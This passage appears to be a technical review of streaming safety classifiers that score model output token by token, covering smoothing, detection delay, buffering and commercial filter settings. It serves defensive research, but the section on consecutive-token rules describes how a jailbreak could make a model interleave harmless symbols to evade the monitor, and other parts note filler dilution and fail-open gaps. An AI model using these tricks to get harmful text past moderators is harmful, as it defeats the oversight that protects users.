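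Some sequential methods judge the text as a whole instead of looking for a change within it. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) tests whether a person or a language model wrote a text, without fixing the text's length in advance. *TRACE* (2026) applies a cumulative score to safety. Its detector estimates a risk q_t for each token and combines the estimates as

R_t = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_t)

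This total can never fall. If every token of a harmless reply has a risk of 0.001, R_t passes 50% at token 693, whereas a CUSUM with a suitable reference would keep returning to zero. *TRACE* also notes that a threshold crossing doesn't show where the harmful content begins, because the training data has no labels for onset.

CUSUM estimates the onset as the token after the last reset. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this estimate to locate adversarial suffixes, strings that attackers append to a prompt to defeat a model's safeguards. The method adds up how unpredictable each prompt token is compared with a baseline. A moderator could likewise use the last reset to decide how much of a flagged reply to remove.

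That detector sets its reference at the baseline. *SafeDream* (2026), which adds up one risk score per conversation turn to detect jailbreaks spread over several turns, similarly uses the average score of harmless conversations. The sum then has no tendency to fall on harmless text, so random rises persist. This may matter little over a few turns. Over a 1,000-token reply in the moderation example, limiting false flags to 1% would require a threshold of about 220 instead of 7.5. Blatant harm would need about 28 tokens to raise the sum from zero to that threshold, compared with 2.6 when the reference is halfway between the two averages.

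## When does something other than a fixed average work better?

A fixed average weights each token by its position, regardless of its content. Several newer classifiers learn from labelled text which tokens matter. Their clearest gains are on expert discussion full of dangerous-sounding terms and on long sessions with intermittent harmful passages. The gains mostly disappear on short, isolated requests. The published comparisons measure how much harm each method detects, so they don't show how many tokens earlier a learned method detects it.

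### Training against keywords

Averaging can't remove the false alarms in a virology lecture, because technical terms keep the scores high throughout. He and colleagues attribute these errors partly to the training loss. The softmax-weighted loss of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gives the most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so a probe can do well in training by recognising a few technical terms. He and colleagues kept the linear probe, the 16-token window mean and the exchange-level labels, and made two changes to the loss.

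The first change, Top-K pooling, scores a whole exchange as the mean of its K highest window means, with K = 8, and the loss compares this score with the label. To reduce the loss, the probe has to produce high means for eight windows in a harmful exchange and keep even the eight highest means low in a harmless one.

Eight windows are less evidence than they seem, because the formula allows them to overlap. Eight consecutive 16-token windows span only 23 tokens and all share nine of them. In the earlier reply with logits of −4 and one spike of 12, sixteen windows contain the spike and each has a mean of −3. The top eight therefore average −3, the same as the single highest window. Top-K makes a difference for runs of tokens. If 16 harmful tokens in a row score 4 and the rest score −4, the highest window mean is 4 but the top eight average 3. The run must reach 23 harmful tokens for the top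 eight to average 4.

Top-K may also help by giving much more correction to mildly suspicious passages in long harmless exchanges. Suppose a harmless exchange has 1,000 windows, eight with a mean of −1 and the rest at −4. The softmax weights give those eight windows 14% of the loss, while Top-K gives them all of it. This could matter for He and colleagues' long exchanges about chemical and biological weapons.

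The second change, segment variance regularisation or SegVar, penalises uneven scores. It gives each window mean m_t a weight p_t = sigmoid(m_t/2), computes the weighted mean μ, and adds a small multiple of the weighted variance to the loss:

penalty = Σ p_t · (m_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

If 84 windows have a mean of −4 and 16 have a mean of 0, the penalty is about 4. If all 100 windows are at +3, the penalty is zero, so only the Top-K loss pushes down scores that are uniformly too high. He and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.01 and apply it only to harmless exchanges, because a harmful exchange can legitimately have uneven scores, for instance when a dangerous request and a later elaboration are far apart. Also applying it to harmful exchanges lowered every Top-K result on the chemistry tests.

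Both changes affect training only. When the probe runs, it still uses an EMA with α = 0.1, so any improvement comes from better token scores.

He and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The biology tests combined a set of 7,000 attacks and 11,000 harmless WildChat exchanges with Bio-Conv, a set of harmful and harmless biology conversations. The chemistry tests paired 895 attacks with 3,127 harmless items, mostly science questions. The scores below are log-space AUROC, which summarises the detection rate as the false positive rate on harmless items ranges from 0.1% to 10%, giving more weight to the lower false positive rates. A perfect classifier scores 100.

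| Training method | Biology: Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 | Chemistry: Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window mean, softmax weights | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| The same with SegVar | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Top-K | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Top-K with SegVar | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

Top-K accounts for most of the gain in biology. The chemistry gains are only 2 to 3 points, and on Llama 3.1 that is about as large as the variation between training runs.

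Most of the biology gain comes from Bio-Conv. On Qwen3, the full method improved the score by 7 points on the attacks and WildChat exchanges but by about 32 points on Bio-Conv. Ordinary chat rarely mentions pathogens, so a keyword detector can tell it from an attack, but Bio-Conv's harmless conversations are on the same subject as its harmful ones. Bio-Conv is an in-house collection, which makes the largest result hard for others to check.

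The probe still reacts to keywords. He and colleagues generated 448 plainly innocent prompts that contain alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues and translation requests. Every probe and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. Most of the probes, including the new one, wrongly flagged conversations about a video game in which the player spreads a virus. A long technical discussion can also produce high scores over many windows, which is the pattern that Top-K treats as evidence of harm.

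K also had to suit the data. Performance improved from K = 4 to K = 8 and fell at K = 16. In chemistry, the choice of activations mattered at least as much. Reading the outputs of the feed-forward layers instead of the residual stream (the running total passed from layer to layer) raised the score by 7 to 12 points.

### Learned weights inside a window

Kramár and colleagues changed how a window combines its tokens. Their probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network. From the result it computes a value v_j, which plays the part of the logit, and an attention score a_j, which determines the token's weight. The average over a window of w tokens is

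Σ exp(a_j) · v_j / Σ exp(a_j)

They used ten attention heads, each with its own learned weights, over windows of ten tokens, and took the highest window average as the prompt's score. If all the attention scores are equal, each head computes an ordinary window mean.

Weighting tokens unequally could reduce both false alarms and delay. Suppose a ten-token window contains nine tokens with a value of −4, and the newest token is a harmless technical term with a value of 12. A plain mean rises to −2.4, but if the probe has learned to give such terms a twentieth of the normal weight, the average stays at −3.9. Suppose instead that the newest token is the first harmful one, with a value of 4. A plain mean rises only to −3.2, but if the probe gives this token 20 times the normal weight, the average reaches 1.5 immediately. The plain mean would need seven harmful tokens to reach that value.

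Learned weights can fail because the probe computes the value and the weight from the same activations, so a term that distorts one may well distort the other. Giving the harmless term 20 times the normal weight would bring the average to 7. A fixed average limits the effect of any one token regardless of what the classifier has learned, a guarantee that learned weights don't provide.

The MultiMax probe, from the same work, takes each head's highest value over the prompt and adds up these maxima instead of averaging. Kramár and colleagues designed it for long prompts, where a weighted average over the whole prompt can dilute a short harmful passage.

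With several heads, MultiMax can combine evidence from distant tokens. If one head reaches 3 at token 50 and another reaches 3 at token 900, the total is 6 even though no single token scored above 3 on either head. The drawback for streaming is that the total can never fall. As a harmless reply gets longer, each head has more chances to produce an unusually high value, and after a harmful request the score stays high.

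In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the probe with ten-token windows had less than a third of the weighted error of the EMA probe. The difference doesn't come from its attention weights alone, because it also applied a neural network to every token, while the EMA probe was linear. Both probes scored prompts, so there was no detection delay to measure.

He et al. retested the rolling-window attention design in their own setting, where a plain 16-token mean with softmax-weighted training beat it in five of six combinations of model and subject. On Llama 3.1, the attention probe scored 56.5 in biology and 70.1 in chemistry, against 65.4 and 78.9 for the plain mean. The probe failed mostly on Bio-Conv, where it scored under 20. It did well on the attacks and WildChat exchanges, so it had apparently learned to tell biology from ordinary chat. It was also trained on the maximum over windows, which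 may have encouraged that shortcut more than the attention weights did.

### Averages with a variable smoothing factor

An EMA gives every new token the same share α of the average. A more general recurrence lets the share change:

s_t = (1 − g_t) · s_(t−1) + g_t · c_t

Here c_t is the new evidence and g_t, called a gate, lies between 0 and 1. If c_t is the logit and g_t is fixed at α, this is the EMA. A learned classifier can instead compute the gate from the current token. A gate of 0.05 smooths heavily, while a gate of 0.8 replaces most of the old average with new evidence.

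Suppose the average is −4. If a harmless token spikes to 12 and the gate is 0.05, the average rises only to −3.2. If a clearly harmful token scores 4 and the gate is 0.8, the average jumps to 2.4. The EMA with α = 0.118 would need 13 such harmful tokens to reach that level. As with attention weights, the gate works only if the classifier can distinguish the two tokens.

Attention can also run as a recurrence. The moderator keeps two running totals, one of exp(a_t) · v_t and one of exp(a_t), and divides the first by the second. In this form, old tokens never lose their weight, so after 1,000 ordinary tokens, a new token with 20 times the normal weight makes up only 2% of the average. If the moderator multiplies both totals by 0.9 before adding each new token, that token makes up 69% of the average, and an ordinary new token makes up 10%. If all the attention scores are equal, this gives an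 EMA with α = 0.1.

*Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (Makelov, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) describes OpenAI's classifiers, which belong to this family. According to Alfano and colleagues' summary, a small neural network processes the activations at each token, attention with decay combines the tokens, and the training labels apply to whole turns of a conversation.

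The streaming safeguard in *Kelp* uses gates that depend on the current token and the previous state. The state is a list of numbers, each with its own gate, so some can change quickly while others hold older evidence. Unlike an EMA, which needs a fixed starting value, the safeguard computes its starting state from a learned summary of the user's prompt, so the state can begin higher after a suspicious request.

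A final step extends each update slightly in the direction the state is moving, to anticipate rising risk. The setting used on live text is 1/2048, which is equivalent to increasing every gate by about 0.05%, so this step can hardly shorten the delay.

The training loss can also make scores smoother. *Kelp* has labels only for complete replies, so its loss pushes the scores of the last ten tokens towards the reply's label and those of the first ten towards "harmless". This assumes that no reply is harmful from its opening words. Another term penalises every change between neighbouring scores. A spike that rises by 16 and falls back adds 32 to the total change, while a lasting rise of 8 adds 8. A third term penalises falling scores. The classifier therefore learns to produce a low, flat score that rises once and stays up.

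The following results separate the effect of the recurrent state from that of this loss. They are F1 scores out of 100 on replies to two sets of prompts. "Last token" uses only the last token's score, while "any token" flags a reply if any token's score indicates harm, as a streaming moderator would.

| Classifier | WildGuard prompts, last token | WildGuard prompts, any token | S-Eval prompts, last token | S-Eval prompts, any token |
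|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, no memory | 24 | 50 | 70 | 78 |
| With recurrent state | 84 | 51 | 90 | 90 |
| With the new loss, no memory | 67 | 41 | 89 | 85 |
| With both | 85 | 83 | 93 | 92 |

On the WildGuard prompts, the recurrent state greatly improved the final verdict but barely changed the streaming result. The ordinary loss supervised only the last token, so nothing in training kept the classifier's earlier scores low. The new loss alone made the streaming result worse, perhaps because a classifier without memory can't produce a score that stays high. The recurrent state and the new loss together raised the streaming result by 33 points.

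*Kelp* doesn't compare its recurrent state with the alternative that needs the least computation, the same memoryless classifier plus an EMA. The EMA might have removed many of the false flags. F1 also depends on each classifier's threshold, so calibrating all four to the same false positive rate could change the gaps in F1.

The penalty on falling scores works for a system that stops at the first flag, but not for one that keeps generating, because the score would stay high even if the model went on to refuse.

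### The Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI designed their Iris Cyber Probe for that second kind of system. It monitors AI agents for misuse in cyberattacks. These agents use software tools to work through long tasks. The probe's score should rise on a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later provides harmful help.

At each token, the Iris probe reads the activations at one layer of Reflection AI's Beam model and compresses 5,120 numbers to 64. A recurrent layer called a minGRU then updates a state of 128 numbers, and a weighted sum of the state gives the logit. The probe has about 350,000 learned parameters. In a minGRU, the gates and the new evidence depend only on the current token's features, not on the previous state. Each of the 128 numbers is therefore an exponential average whose smoothing factor changes from token to token.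 Iris applies no further smoothing to its logits, but they still depend heavily on earlier tokens through the state.

The labels are much finer than in the work on chemical and biological weapons. A language model divided each session into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation. It then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each passage, using the conversation up to that point. If the answers left the verdict uncertain, the passage got no label. The training set had 52,387 sessions and just over a million labelled passages, 22% of them harmful.

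Alfano and colleagues use a version of the softmax-weighted loss from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, applied within each passage and with a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1. At 0.1, a token that scores half a point above another gets about 150 times as much weight, so training uses almost only the highest score in the passage.

They compared Iris with five other designs on the same labels. The measure below summarises detection at false positive rates up to 10%, and is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The passage column shows how well a classifier locates harm, and the session column shows how well it recognises sessions that contain harm anywhere.

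| Classifier | Memory | Window on the logits | Passages | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | minGRU | 1 | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Mamba-2 | another recurrent layer | 4 | 0.878 | 0.947 |
| Local attention with minGRU | last 2,048 tokens and a recurrent summary | 4 | 0.875 | 0.949 |
| Global attention | all earlier tokens | 1 | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| MLP, a small neural network | none | 1 | 0.835 | 0.939 |
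| Fixed-query attention | weighted average without decay | 1 | 0.786 | 0.930 |

The standard errors are between 0.005 and 0.008, so the first four designs are hard to rank. All four locate harm better than the memoryless MLP. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless validation sessions, Iris detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test sessions and the MLP detected 83.3%. Iris also flagged slightly more harmless passages (10.8% against 8.7%), so part of its lead in detection comes from a more sensitive setting. Iris still does clearly better on the measure in the table, which covers a range of thresholds.

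The weighted average without decay was the worst design for locating harm, worse even than using no memory. It covers everything since the session began, and the median session had about 19,000 tokens, so a new harmful passage raises the average only slightly and an old one keeps it high. For long sessions, discounting older tokens appears to matter more than learning the weights.

Recognising harmful sessions is easier, and the six designs differ by only 0.02 on that task. The differences disappear on isolated requests, which contain little earlier text to remember. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single prompts about cybersecurity, the same measure was 0.867 for Iris, 0.866 for the MLP and 0.873 for fixed-query attention, with standard errors above 0.01.

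Training on passage labels made a larger difference than any choice of memory. Alfano and colleagues trained two otherwise identical minGRU probes, one on passage labels and one on a single label per session. The passage-label probe scored 0.900 at locating harmful requests and 0.863 at locating harmful help from the model, compared with 0.641 and 0.614 for the session-label probe. The session-label probe was slightly better at judging whole sessions, at 0.958 against 0.947. Two further pairs, trained at different learning rates, showed the same pattern.

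Learned memory also helps only when there is enough training data. With 10,000 labelled passages, the minGRU and the MLP performed about equally well, but the minGRU did better with larger training sets. A team with only a few thousand labels may gain nothing from replacing an EMA with a recurrent layer.

### Windows of 1 and 4 against a window of 16

Alfano and colleagues also included smoothing in their hyperparameter search. For each of the six designs, they tried three layers, windows of one token (no smoothing) and four tokens, three learning rates, two learning-rate schedules and three loss temperatures, for a total of 648 settings across the designs. In the main comparison, they kept Iris's own configuration fixed and chose the settings of the other five designs on validation data. Three of those five ended up with no smoothing and two with a four-token window.

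Iris, the attention designs and the MLP all worked best without smoothing. Iris and the attention designs combine tokens internally, so further averaging may well be redundant for them. That wouldn't explain the result for the MLP, which doesn't combine tokens. In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, a linear probe worked best with a window of about 16 tokens.

One possible explanation is that a window of four is too short to help. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging over four tokens reduces the spread of the errors by only 6%, compared with 22% for a window of 16. If the MLP's errors are this strongly correlated, the search covered only no smoothing and very light smoothing, and left out the longer windows at which averaging begins to help.

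The search also doesn't isolate the effect of the window, because each reported configuration is the best of many that differ in several ways at once. The winner without smoothing may have won because of its layer or learning rate, or by a margin smaller than the variation between training runs. Isolating the effect would require training MLPs that differ only in window length, including 16 and 64.

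The labels may also explain part of the disagreement. A long window keeps a probe trained on exchange-level labels from relying on a single keyword. Passage labels discourage that shortcut directly, because a keyword in a harmful request may also appear in the refusal that follows, which is labeled harmless. The MLP therefore needs smoothing less during training, even if smoothing would still reduce noise in use.

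The difference in false-alarm limits probably explains little, because the two limits lead to similar thresholds. Allowing false alarms in 5% of 19,000-token sessions permits about one independent error per 380,000 tokens, while Anthropic's limit of 0.1% of exchanges permits one per million tokens if each exchange is 1,000 tokens long.

The two studies also differed in their subjects and types of conversation. Anthropic's linear probe read every layer, while the MLP read one layer and could respond to combinations of features. Anthropic varied the window in training but ran the probe with an EMA, whereas Alfano and colleagues used the same window in both training and use. The Iris search gives a team with passage labels good reason to include "no smoothing" among its options. Alfano and colleagues never tried a window of 16, so the search is weak evidence against one.

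### Requiring several unsafe tokens in a row

A much simpler alternative, which needs no training, is to flag a reply only when r consecutive scores reach the threshold. Qwen3Guard-Stream does this with r = 2. The rule is equivalent to replacing the window mean with the lowest score in the window, so a single spike cannot cause a flag, however high it is. A high enough spike can still push a mean past the threshold. In the reply with logits of −4 and one spike of 12, a two-token mean reaches 4.

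The cost is that one low score restarts the count. If each harmful token independently reaches the threshold with probability p, the mean wait for r in a row is

(1/p^r − 1)/(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, that is 2.3 tokens for r = 2, 5.2 for r = 4 and 44 for r = 16. Requiring a long run is therefore impractical unless the scores stay high almost without interruption. Qwen3Guard-Stream's training encourages such steady scores because its labels mark every token after the onset as unsafe.

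As with averages, a fair comparison requires recalibrating the threshold for each method. The table uses the earlier example, in which harmless logits average −4, the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the false-flag rate is one per 100,000 tokens. Harmful logits average 4 for blatant harm and 0 for subtle harm.

| Rule | Threshold | Delay, blatant harm | Delay, subtle harm |
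|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 6.66 | 7 | 260 |
| 2 in a row | 2.83 | 3.6 | 68 |
| 3 in a row | 1.06 | 3.9 | 38 |
| 4 in a row | −0.03 | 4.6 | 29 |
| Window mean, M = 16 | −1.33 | 6 | 11 |

For blatant harm, requiring two tokens in a row to reach the threshold halves the delay of the unsmoothed score and comes close to the 3-token delay of a four-token window. For subtle harm, the rule is much slower than the 16-token mean because it uses only whether each score reached the threshold. A run of scores just below the threshold has no effect, and a very high score counts no more than one that barely reaches it.

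Requiring consecutive high scores, like averaging, works less well when errors clump together. Suppose one harmless token in a thousand wrongly reaches the threshold. If the errors are independent, requiring two in a row reduces the share of harmless 1,000-token replies flagged from 63% to about 0.1%. If each error has a 50% chance of being followed by another at the next token, the same requirement reduces the share only from 39% to 22%.

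An attacker could also exploit the restart. If a jailbreak makes the model put a harmless symbol after every harmful word, and the classifier scores the symbols low, two unsafe tokens in a row may never occur. The same trick lowers an average, but the harmful scores still count toward it. He and colleagues warn that an attacker could use harmless filler to dilute the evidence their probe relies on, and they did not test the probe against adaptive attackers.

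## How does smoothing delay combine with the other delays in a live system?

At 50 tokens per second, a smoothing delay of 12 tokens lasts 0.24 seconds. A live system can add three more delays: waiting for a batch of tokens, computing the scores, and stopping the server from sending text. If the system shows text immediately, the reader sees any harmful text produced during these delays. If it holds text back instead, every user waits longer, including those with harmless replies.

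### From onset to stop

Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 ms, and a reply turns harmful at token 401. The moderator uses the 16-token window mean with a threshold of 2, which gave a delay of 12 tokens for a sudden, noise-free onset. It scores tokens in batches of ten, taking 10 ms per batch, and the server takes another 50 ms to stop sending. The times below start when the model begins token 401.

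| Event | Added time | Time since onset |
|---|---|---|
| The average reaches the threshold, at token 412 | 240 ms | 240 ms |
| The batch fills, at token 420 | 160 ms | 400 ms |
| The moderator finishes computing | 10 ms | 410 ms |
| The server stops sending | 50 ms | 460 ms |

By then the server has sent 23 harmful tokens, nearly twice the smoothing delay. In general,

harmful tokens sent ≈ smoothing delay + batch wait + speed × (computation time + stopping time)

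The batch wait depends on where the harm begins. With batches of ten, it ranges from 0 to 9 tokens and averages 4.5. A small change in smoothing may therefore make no difference to a particular reply. If the delay here fell from 12 tokens to 11, the moderator would still wait for token 420. If it fell to 6, the batch ending at token 410 would trigger the flag, and the reader would see 13 harmful tokens instead of 23. Averaged over many replies, the reader sees one fewer harmful token for each token cut from the smoothing delay.

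The moderator should also check the average at every token in the batch, not only the last. With a four-token window, a four-token harmful passage at the start of a ten-token batch has left the window by the time the batch ends.

Faster generation increases the share of harmful tokens that get through because of computing and stopping. At 200 tokens per second, the smoothing delay lasts 60 ms, but the reader still gets 12 harmful tokens during it. The 60 ms for computing and stopping now lets through 12 tokens instead of 3. Smoothing adds almost no computation.

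### Showing text at once or holding it back

A system can keep harmful text off the screen with a buffer of B tokens, showing each token only after the moderator has scored it and the next B − 1 tokens without a flag. With B = 1, the system shows each token as soon as the moderator has scored it without a flag.

The next table uses the same speed, computation time and stopping time, but the moderator scores each token separately instead of in batches. Waiting time starts when the model begins generating the reply's first token.

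| Release rule | Wait for the first token | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 ms | 15 |
| B = 1 | 30 ms | 11 |
| B = 6 | 130 ms | 6 |
| B = 12 | 250 ms | 0 |

If the server releases each token only after scoring it, readers see no extra text while the classifier computes a score or the system stops the stream. The buffer then has to cover only the smoothing delay. If the classifier scored tokens in batches, readers would also wait for each batch to fill, and the text would arrive in bursts.

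The extra wait comes mainly at the start. After that, text arrives at the usual speed but slightly behind the model. The system can release the remaining tokens together when the reply ends. Few people read 50 tokens per second, so most would probably notice only the later start.

Whether a buffer is worthwhile depends on the harm. Twelve tokens of a long set of weapon-making instructions may reveal very little, but a slur or a person's home address can cause harm in fewer than twelve. A system could also use a buffer only after a suspicious prompt, so most users wouldn't have to wait.

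### What a buffer leaves exposed

A buffer as long as the average smoothing delay doesn't protect every reader, because noise makes some flags arrive later than average. In the earlier example with independent noise and a recalibrated threshold, the 16-token window has a mean delay of about 6 tokens. With B = 6, readers would still see at least one harmful token in up to 30% of harmful replies. Raising B to 9 would reduce that to less than 0.2% and add only 60 ms of waiting at 50 tokens per second. A developer should set the buffer from the longest delays in testing, not the average.

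For subtle harm, the same window needs about 11 tokens to raise a flag, so a nine-token buffer lets about two of them through. When the scores rise gradually over 40 tokens, the flag comes 21 tokens after the rise begins, and a 12-token buffer lets the first nine through. Those nine tokens score only slightly higher than ordinary text, so this may be acceptable.

The buffer gives no protection if the moderator never raises a flag. At the recalibrated threshold, a four-token harmful passage is too short for the noise-free 16-token average to detect, so the reader still sees the whole passage after the buffer's delay.

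### Can the moderator keep pace?

A moderator that runs alongside the model must score tokens as fast as the model produces them. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measure this with the decision ratio:

ρ = guardrail time per decision / generation time per token

If ρ is below 1, the decision on one token is ready before the next token appears. If ρ is above 1, an estimated ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 extra tokens reach the user.

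The StreamGuard classifiers read text instead of activations. On NVIDIA H100 processors, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 9.8 ms per token and the 70-billion-parameter model took 99.2 ms. These figures are averages over 100 runs, each of which began with 1,024 tokens of existing text and measured the next 1,024.

| StreamGuard version | Time per decision | ρ with the 8B model | ρ with the 70B model |
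|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

All the versions kept pace on average, but the largest version had only 0.3 ms to spare with the smaller model, so a slightly slow decision would let another token through.

The formula for extra tokens assumes that the guardrail can start on each token immediately. At ρ = 1.5 it gives one extra token. But a guardrail that scored tokens one at a time would keep falling further behind, and would have scored only about 667 tokens when the model had generated 1,000. To catch up, it would have to score several waiting tokens together, which reintroduces the batch wait.

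The decision ratio also leaves out the smoothing delay, because it covers only the time after the token that triggers the flag. A 12-token delay lasts about 0.12 seconds with the 8B model and 1.2 seconds with the 70B model, far longer than any of the decision times. So even a guardrail with a very low ratio can let 12 harmful tokens through.

### Deciding by the sentence

SentGuard (Yu et al.) checks whole sentences instead of averaging token scores. It collects tokens in a hidden buffer until punctuation ends the sentence. The classifier then checks that sentence together with everything before it, while the model writes the next sentence into the buffer. The reader sees a sentence only after it passes the check.

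Yu and colleagues estimated the cost by replaying responses as simulated streams. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 ms. They calculated how much later a harmless response would finish:

| Method | 20 to 160 tokens per second | 320 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One check after the full response | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Pause the model for every check | 576 ms | 576 ms |
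| Check while the model writes the next chunk | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 ms to generate ten tokens, so each 36 ms check finishes before the next ten are ready and only the last check adds a delay. At 320 tokens per second, the next ten tokens are ready after about 31 ms, so the text waits about 5 ms for each of most checks.

These figures cover the end of the response but not the wait for its first words. At 50 tokens per second, a ten-token sentence appears after 236 ms, compared with 20 ms for the first token in an unmoderated stream. A 60-token sentence would take more than 1.2 seconds. The wait grows with sentence length because the buffer holds each sentence until it is complete, whereas a token buffer holds a fixed number of tokens.

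In return, the classifier judges a complete statement and has 16 chances to raise a false flag in the average response instead of 160. The reader is safe if the classifier flags the sentence in which the harm begins, but if it flags only the next one, the reader has already seen the first. Averaging sentence scores would make a late flag more likely. A mean over four ten-token sentences covers 40 tokens, so even light smoothing could cause a long delay.

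### The Iris serving test

Alfano and colleagues measured these effects on a working server, where many users compete for the same hardware. They ran the Beam model on four NVIDIA B300 processors and placed the Iris Cyber Probe either on one of the four or on a fifth processor of its own. The test used recorded agent tasks, with 1 to 64 simultaneous users and two 20-minute runs per configuration. The software receiving the replies released tokens only after their scores arrived, which corresponds to B = 1.

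With 64 users and a shared processor, the median time to the first token rose from 288 to 385 ms. The median total response time rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds, or to 3.50 seconds when the probe had a separate processor.

The server's output fell by 4.8% with the shared processor and by 0.6% with the separate one. But the separate setup uses five processors instead of four, so its output per processor falls by about a fifth. Sharing is therefore cheaper for a service that can tolerate slower replies.

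On the shared processor, the total time grew by 0.56 seconds, but the time to the first token grew by only about 0.1 seconds, so most of the slowdown seems to occur during generation. Scheduling, moving data and waiting for scores, which operation counts leave out, probably contribute more to it than the probe's arithmetic. Iris needs only about 0.7 million operations per token, which can hardly explain the slowdown.

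Iris uses unsmoothed logits, so these times include no buffer for a smoothing delay. A moderator that needed a 12-token buffer would delay the first token by the time Beam takes to produce 11 more.

A delay during the answer matters less if the flag comes before the answer starts. Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Iris flagged 1,171 before the answer began and 24 during it, and missed the other 87. For attacks like these, a few tokens of delay would have exposed part of the answer in only a small share of cases.

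### Chunk sizes in commercial filters

Commercial filters usually check text in chunks and let the customer choose when to release the text. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a default mode for its Azure OpenAI service that holds each chunk until the filter has approved it. In the optional asynchronous mode, users see each token immediately while the filter runs in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same two modes for Amazon Bedrock, which also holds text back by default.

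NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes the opposite default for the company's NeMo Guardrails software, which sends text to the user first and then checks it in chunks of 200 tokens. Each check also includes 50 tokens from the previous chunk, which helps detect harmful passages that cross a chunk boundary.

Some systems check much smaller chunks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters between checks for agents. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, for a gateway that connects applications to AI models, uses 50 tokens as an example. Kong explains that smaller buffers allow quicker rejection but require more calls to the filter.

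The following table converts these sizes to time at 50 tokens per second, assuming four characters per token:

| Unit | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing delay in the example | 12 tokens | 0.24 s |
| AWS agents, default interval | 50 characters | 0.25 s |
| Kong, example buffer | 50 tokens | 1 s |
| NVIDIA, default chunk | 200 tokens | 4 s |
| Microsoft, asynchronous signal | within about 1,000 characters | up to 5 s |

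With NVIDIA's defaults, harm that begins at a random point in a chunk continues on average for about 100 tokens, or 2 seconds, before the check starts. Reducing a smoothing delay from 12 tokens to 6 would then make little difference, and smaller chunks would help far more.

In Microsoft's example of the asynchronous mode, a user requests the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter detects protected text in a 991-character span that the service has already sent. Microsoft therefore recommends that applications add their own safeguards, such as removing harmful text after it has appeared.

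Holding text back also causes a delay that users can see. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, covers complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in large chunks. Its first suggested remedy is switching to the asynchronous filter, which makes replies appear sooner but can expose readers to harmful text.

A system also needs a rule for when the moderator fails or takes too long. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, and the results include an error message. An application that relies on the filter has to check for that message before it shows the text.

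## How should a smoothing choice be evaluated?

To compare smoothing settings fairly, an evaluator recalibrates the threshold for each one, as in the earlier calculations, then measures how much harm each setting catches and how soon. Most published evaluations of streaming moderators focus on the amount caught, which can make a slow setting look as good as a fast one.

### What to measure

Exchange-level recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the moderator flags, where an exchange is flagged if the score reaches the threshold at any token. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so recall means little on its own. Evaluators usually fix the false positive rate, for instance at 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and then compare recall.

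A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows recall at every false positive rate. The area under the whole curve mostly reflects false positive rates that no chat service could accept, so some evaluators use only the left end. Alfano and colleagues take the area A up to a false positive rate of 10% and rescale it:

partial area score = ½ · [1 + (A − 0.005)/(0.1 − 0.005)]

Random flagging gives an area of 0.005 and perfect detection gives an area of 0.1, so the score runs from 0.5 to 1. A classifier with 80% recall at every false positive rate has an area of 0.08 and a score of 0.895.

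This score can still hide large differences in recall at low false positive rates. Suppose one classifier has 90% recall throughout, while another detects nothing until the false positive rate passes 0.1% and has 90% recall after that. They score 0.947 and 0.943, but only the first is useful to a service that can tolerate false flags on at most 0.1% of exchanges. The logarithmic scale that He and colleagues used gives more weight to low false positive rates.

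None of these measures includes time. The invented example below compares two smoothing settings, X and Y, on five harmful replies. Their thresholds were calibrated on the same harmless traffic. Delay is counted in tokens, with the onset token as 1.

| Harmful reply | Onset | Flag, X | Delay, X | Flag, Y | Delay, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 44 | 4 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 101 | 106 | 6 | 125 | 25 |
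| 3 | 201 | 203 | 3 | 215 | 15 |
| 4 | 301 | 312 | 12 | 380 | 80 |
| 5 | 81 | none | missed | none | missed |

Both settings have a recall of 80%. The mean delay for the replies they catch is 6.3 tokens for X and 35 for Y.

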